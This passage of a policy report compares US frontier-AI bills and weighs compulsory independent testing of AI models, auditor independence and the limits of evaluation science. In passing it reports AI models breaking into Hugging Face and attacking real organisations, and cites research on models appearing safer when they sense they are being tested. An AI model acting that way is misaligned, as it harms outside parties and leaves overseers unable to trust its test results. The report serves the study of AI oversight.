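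The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI deployed GPT-5.5 widely among its own staff before outside testing had finished. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, which now depends on voluntary agreements, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

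The draft would also make developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms a third party. If such a rule had been in force in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI for the break-in without proving that OpenAI was careless.

Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, and on paper it is. A company could not drop government evaluators for writing a critical report, as it can private ones. In practice, much would depend on whether the government had enough skilled people to work inside several companies at once. CAISI had done just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026, which suggests that it would have to grow a great deal. The draft would also do little for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Because it gives the testing to the government, a company could comply fully without any independent private evaluator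 seeing its models.

Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. Eighteen months is a long time in AI, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have taken at least as long to start its first IVO assessments. Any bill that depends on trained evaluators who don't yet exist will have the same difficulty.

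### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part.

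The bill is unusually explicit about access. On request, a developer would have to give the programme whatever it needed, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would try to match the techniques of real attackers and would arrange independent third-party assessments "to the extent feasible".

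The bill requires developers to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but it does not require the model to pass. A developer whose model did badly would get a report and could apparently still deploy the model. The programme's main purpose is to gather evidence for a permanent system of oversight, which the Energy Department would have to propose to Congress. The bill would give testers deeper access than the FRONTIER Act would, but it provides for a weaker response to what they find.

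### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a discussion draft that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That seems right about speed, since the administration took Fable 5 off the market without asking a judge. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could presumably stay in use while the court considered the evidence.

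Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. In 2026 the administration labelled it a supply chain risk and then restricted its two best models, so the company might well doubt that officials would use an emergency power fairly. But the FRONTIER Act addresses that concern through time limits, a prompt hearing and court review, without making the public wait for protection. The lack of licences for evaluators is harder to defend, because a company could look for the most lenient evaluator and no official could disqualify one that did poor work.

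### Which laws could the states keep?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for auditing and verification, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and apply their general laws. The word "new" suggests that existing laws would survive, but the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. The clause has no expiry date, whereas the override in the June draft was much broader but would have lasted three years.

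The clause would almost certainly have blocked both the Massachusetts proposal and California's AB 1. For very large developers, IVO assessments would have replaced at least part of what those bills offer. Mid-tier companies would have faced only a federal compliance audit, and no state could have required evaluations of their models.

Supporters of an override argue that developers offer the same models everywhere and need one set of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the July bill, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, also supports the bill and notes that it generally leaves states to regulate how AI is deployed and used. For frontier models, the patchwork is less of a problem than it sounds because the three state laws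 passed so far are very similar, but it would become a bigger problem if Massachusetts and California each required their own evaluators.

The later bills have moved away from overriding state law. Trahan's revision, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all leave stronger state laws in place, and Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

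Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would override some state laws. Yet the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier criticised a proposed ten-year override as "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. After the leak, Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported.

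### Who supports what

OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act. The July version suited the company's interests fairly well, since it would have replaced a growing number of state rules with one federal system and ruled out the frequent model evaluations that OpenAI opposes in Massachusetts. The endorsement could still be sincere, because the IVO assessments would have exposed OpenAI to more scrutiny than any current American law does.

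On 16 September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups set out its own minimum terms in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The groups want binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits of AI models, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, so support extends well beyond the AI safety community. FAR.AI, which also signed, sells model testing to developers and could gain business from mandatory audits, although it caps how much money it takes from developers.

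Of the coalition's three demands, the July FRONTIER Act meets only the one for mandatory audits. It would let the government set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each company would still choose its own risk thresholds. Trahan's revision also meets the demand on state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three demands, if the coalition counts government evaluators as independent.

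The White House is not known to have publicly backed any of these bills. In 2025 it wanted to limit state AI laws, a position that conflicts with the three newest bills. The accord it signed with six companies in September relies on self-regulation, and its AI task force has until mid-February 2027 to develop a policy.

### What happens in January

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, even if it has passed the House or the Senate. Sponsors who want to continue have to reintroduce their bills under new numbers, and committees have to start over.

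In late August, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September markup. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that House committees approved 11 other AI measures over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

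The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has been before the Senate for more than a year without passing. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with a month left in this Congress, so he is unlikely to have expected it to pass before the session ends. The SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's proposal are still drafts, so the end of this Congress in January would only delay them.

Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help Trahan, Schiff, Jacobs and Beyer get hearings and votes. The sponsors will still need Republican support to pass a law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter, Maloy, who says in the release from Jacobs's office that the bill lets Utah and other states set their own safeguards.

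## Arguments for and against compulsory access

No law now in force in the European Union or the United States gives a private evaluator a right to test a frontier model. The argument for creating a legal duty rests on five premises:

1. A company's tests of its own models are not enough.
2. Outsiders with adequate access find problems that insiders miss.
3. Voluntary access is selective, and companies can withdraw it.
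4. A law can define adequate access without freezing methods that soon go out of date.
5. Enough competent, independent testers exist, or would appear if a law created the demand.

Someone who rejects one of these premises can still support some kinds of law. The argument for requiring companies to hire outside testers depends on all five, but the argument for a safe harbour for researchers depends on far less.

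### Why a company's own tests fall short

Aviation illustrates the risk of self-testing. According to Brundage and colleagues, the US regulator let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator's interests reported "undue pressure" from management. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

AI companies have at least as much freedom to assess their own products as Boeing had. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI.

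The companies can reply that they know their models best and have disclosed embarrassing failures. Anthropic found its models' attacks on real organisations by searching its own records, and an outside evaluator had run the faulty test environments. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Holz credits the companies for reporting such incidents but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. The disclosures reflect well on the companies that made them, but they don't show how many incidents went unreported.

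### Do outsiders find what insiders miss?

Outside testers sometimes find problems that the company missed. UK AISI took six hours to break safeguards that OpenAI was preparing to launch, and two outsiders who spent three weeks on OpenAI's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses. In other cases, such as Apollo Research's tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4 and METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, the outsiders mostly confirmed what the company already believed, which is still useful to the public.

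A more serious objection is that finding a problem may change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, Belfer Center, November 2026) covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports on frontier models. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public and attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings that the researchers could track, and only one case led to binding action.

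Companies may have acted on some of the 154 warnings, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly or without crediting the tester counts as not having responded. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding made any difference, and a right of access alone would not change that. Casper and colleagues conclude that formal rules on response, repair and follow-up could help, which seems right. The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes such rules.

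Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* asks how to make the results useful now that key companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. Two cases support the title's distinction between access and evidence. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra produced little evidence about the model's alignment, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence from Anthropic. Testers need enough time and the right tools to turn access into evidence, and they have to publish enough of it for others to check.

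### How unreliable is voluntary access?

Five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 survey had named no outside testers for their flagship models. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers whom companies do invite now get days instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence.

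Bak-Coleman argues that the evaluators' own standard cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. An evaluator can disclose a payment, but wanting to be invited back is inherent to the work.

One argument against compulsory access is that voluntary access, such as METR's employee-like access to Anthropic, has gone further than any American law would have required. Companies also sometimes invite critics back, as Anthropic did with Apollo, so there is much stronger evidence that companies are selective than that they punish critics. A legal duty could also make generous companies more cautious, since an evaluator's findings might lead to a fine. These are good reasons to treat a legal requirement as a minimum and let companies offer more, but they don't address companies that invite no evaluators.

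### Can a law keep up with the technology?

Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards take years to update, while AI changes within months. The amount of computation used in pre-training was an early test for deciding which models to regulate, but it has become a poorer guide as companies rely more on reinforcement learning and on letting models compute for longer before answering. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave society exposed.

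A badly drafted rule can fail even when the technology is simpler than frontier models. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology.

One way around the problem is to define access relative to what the company's own staff have, as the EU's code of practice and the Commission's rules on access both do. If a company develops a tool for suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, outsiders can then ask for it without anyone amending the law. This standard alone would reward a company that hardly tests its models, so a law also needs to set a minimum level of access, such as to a helpful-only version of the model and the raw chain of thought.

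Words like "adequate" and "reasonably necessary" will still cause disputes. If the company decides them, a flexible definition helps the evaluator very little. The premise therefore holds only if a regulator or court can settle them quickly, preferably before the model is on sale.

Fathom prefers the FRONTIER Act's approach, in which the law sets one public standard and licensed verifiers compete, improving their methods as the science develops. Fathom says it developed and championed this model, so it has a stake in the outcome. Philanthropists fund it, and it refuses corporate donations, including from frontier developers.

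The model deals well with outdated methods, but competition improves quality only if customers want quality, and the customers here are the companies being examined. Revoking licences is also a slow way to punish poor work when catastrophes are rare. If a careless verifier's clients together have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the verifier has about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), and its record will look the same as a careful competitor's. To tell the two apart, regulators would have to study smaller incidents and repeat some of the verifiers' tests. Fathom itself wants the FRONTIER Act to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

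### Are there enough testers?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and CAISI had substantially fewer resources. The field has grown since. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions new researchers, contractors who became full-time staff, and an experienced chief operating officer.

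Outside testing of frontier models would take roughly 39 people working 220 days a year. This assumes that nine developers each release four frontier models a year, and that each release needs outside tests for the four risks in the EU's code, which makes 144 tests. If three people spend 20 business days on each test, the total is 8,640 person-days.

The field therefore seems large enough in total, but the tests for loss of control alone would occupy about ten of those people, and Apollo, one of the few organisations that specialise in such tests, had at most 20 staff across all roles. Launches also tend to bunch together, and evaluators need time between them to build new tests. If a law covered 300 models a year, as the EU's threshold eventually might, the loss-of-control tests would need about 330 people, perhaps the entire field.

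The tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked the company for a harder version of a popular hacking test, using serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

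Demand for testing could attract more testers, as it did in consumer product safety, where laboratories emerged to serve manufacturers who needed certification. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. The European think tank interface wants the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and it wants the EU and its member states to support the market with grants and competitions.

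As the field grows, keeping evaluators independent may be harder than hiring more staff. Bak-Coleman notes that the evaluators' standard allows their donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and a fast-growing field will need many donors or paying clients. This is the weakest of the five premises at present. Its weakness is a reason to start with the few largest developers and give evaluators time to prepare. A broad duty that took effect next year would probably produce many hurried tests.

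### Is the science good enough for a law?

Even a good evaluator can't show that a frontier model is safe. UK AISI has called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, but considers them critical for encouraging companies to improve. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all. California lawmakers are already struggling with this problem, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

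A test that finds no dangerous abilities may also mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, evaluators have to be confident that they haven't missed an ability that criminals could exploit. They can be more confident if they can use methods that criminals can't, such as fine-tuning a model without safety training. But this added confidence depends on nobody stealing the weights, because a thief could use the same methods.

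A licensing law would make a model's release depend on its test results, which could make the tests less reliable. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a model may present itself as more trustworthy than it is, particularly if it infers that it has to appear safe before the company will release it.

These problems weaken clean results much more than findings of weakness. A working jailbreak is solid evidence of a weakness even if the science is immature, but failing to find one proves little. A law can therefore require a company to fix what testers find without treating a clean report as proof of safety. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act require only evidence of danger. An approval system like the one in the MONITOR Act must rely more on clean results, so immature science is a stronger argument against it.

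The objection that the tests are imperfect also applies to the companies, which already rely on them when deciding whether to release models. The science of testing is also improving. In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the EU completed their first joint guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), though they still had open questions about testing AI agents.

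### False assurance

Many people believe a clean financial audit means there is no fraud, but auditors promise less than that. Accountants call this difference the "expectations gap". It could be wider in AI, where an auditor can truthfully pass a company for following a weak safety policy.

A company may not even have to publish a result. GovAI's paper on embedded assessments considers an option in which evaluators disclose only the company's name and the review's purpose and dates. This avoids the risks of publishing secrets and gives readers limited assurance that a review took place, but it doesn't tell them what the evaluators found.

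*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, makes the more hostile argument that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If outsiders have to demonstrate a danger before anyone acts, a company can go ahead without showing that its model is safe. This is a fair criticism of a law that accepts testing in place of other duties, or protects companies in court for passing a shallow audit. It doesn't apply to every law, since a legislature can require tests and still make the company prove its model is safe.

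Voluntary tests already create false assurance, and no American law specifies what their reports must contain. A legal duty could require each report to state which model version the testers had, what they asked for but didn't get, and which risks they left out. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter usefully suggests letting evaluators publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. Readers who see experts disagree in a report are less likely to mistake it for a guarantee.

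### What financial auditing can teach

Companies that choose and pay their auditors have a reason to prefer lenient ones. Financial auditing has had this problem for more than a century. The audited company still pays, and auditors have repeatedly missed or tolerated fraud at important clients.

The biggest American audit reform followed the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron, which also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The next year, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The board sets standards, inspects audits and can bar firms from auditing these companies. But companies still pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues report that conflicts of interest have persisted, along with a focus on procedure that can miss wider problems. Scandals have also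 continued, including the 2020 collapse of the German payments company Wirecard after years of audits.

AI auditing has no equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors under the White House's September accord. The question is a good one, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit inspector that could pay its staff more than the government does. Governments would approve its standards, and several governments could appoint board members so that no single administration controlled it.

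One way to check an auditor is to give a second auditor the same access and compare their conclusions. This may work better for AI models than for financial accounts, because a company can save a checkpoint and let another tester run the same test on it.

Auditors' dependence on payment from the companies they audit is harder to fix. Insurers could hire the auditors instead, since an insurer loses money if an auditor overlooks a risk. Auditors could also be funded by a levy on the whole industry, so that their income wouldn't depend on any one client. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence about which works best. The risk that auditors will be lenient is a strong argument for inspecting them and against letting companies choose them freely. It is a weaker argument against compulsory testing, since companies also choose the testers when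 testing is voluntary.

### Delay, cost and small companies

Compulsory tests could hold back useful products and security fixes. A company following the EU's code may need eight weeks to find an evaluator and complete a test. But much of this can overlap with the company's own work, and the delay shrinks if outsiders start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests, so release is no longer the important barrier. If he is right, the most useful outside tests would happen earlier in development and would not delay a launch.

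Providing access costs the biggest developers little. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, which is 0.08% of the annual revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a start-up might abandon a product over such a bill. Revenue thresholds protect small firms, but they could exempt Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritize selling products. A threshold based on spending or on the model's abilities would avoid this but might burden a harmless company.

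Voluntary testing puts careful companies at a competitive disadvantage, because they bear a cost that their rivals can avoid. Requiring every large developer to provide access would remove that disadvantage.

### Could governments do it all?

The case for leaving tests to the government is stronger than private evaluators tend to admit. UK AISI's technical staff is larger than the entire staff of either METR or Apollo was at the end of 2025. Governments also have classified information. Many struggle to hire experts, but UK AISI shows that this isn't inevitable.

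A better reason to keep private testers is that governments have interests of their own. A second opinion is valuable when officials may want to punish a company, or to protect one that supplies the military. Private testers can also check for dangers that concern the public more than they concern the security services, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm.

If a country already had a strong institute, as Britain does, and could have only one compulsory system, giving that institute a legal right of access would be the safer choice. This would take less time than building a market of private testers, and developers could not replace the institute after a critical report.

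### Four designs for a law

A legislator can choose from at least four designs. A *duty to commission tests* requires the company to hire an outside evaluator. A *government right to test* lets officials, or experts they appoint, demand access to a model. A *researcher's right to access* lets qualified academics apply for access and a regulator overrule a refusal. A *safe harbour* protects people who test models they can already access.

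The table shows which premises each design needs.

| Premise | Duty to commission tests | Government right to test | Researcher's right to access | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own tests fall short | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders with adequate access find more | Yes | Yes, if the outsiders are officials | Yes | Only that ordinary access reveals some problems |
| Voluntary access is unreliable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only that companies may ban or sue researchers |
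| A law can define adequate access | Yes | Partly, as officials can decide case by case | Yes | No |
| Enough private testers exist | Yes | No, but the government needs skilled staff | Partly, as nobody has to apply | No |

The duty to commission tests is the most demanding design, but it is the only one of the three relying on private testers that ensures somebody examines each model. The government's right of access, which the European Commission now has, avoids the shortage of private testers but works only if officials are willing to use it.

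A legal right of access for researchers would bring in people with questions that companies and governments don't think to ask. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cites the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent. Giving a university a helpful-only model is more dangerous than sharing platform data under that act, so the regulator would have to vet security as well as academic credentials.

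The safe harbour is the easiest option to adopt and needs the fewest assumptions. It would remove the threat of punishment, but not other barriers that Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* describes, such as blocked requests, and it would not give researchers access to unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues also warn against drafting it so broadly that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

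A legislature can combine these designs. If it doubts there are enough testers, it could adopt a safe harbour and a government right immediately, then require the largest developers to commission tests once it has licensed enough evaluators. Under any of the designs, it could also require companies to respond publicly to serious findings, which needs no extra testers.
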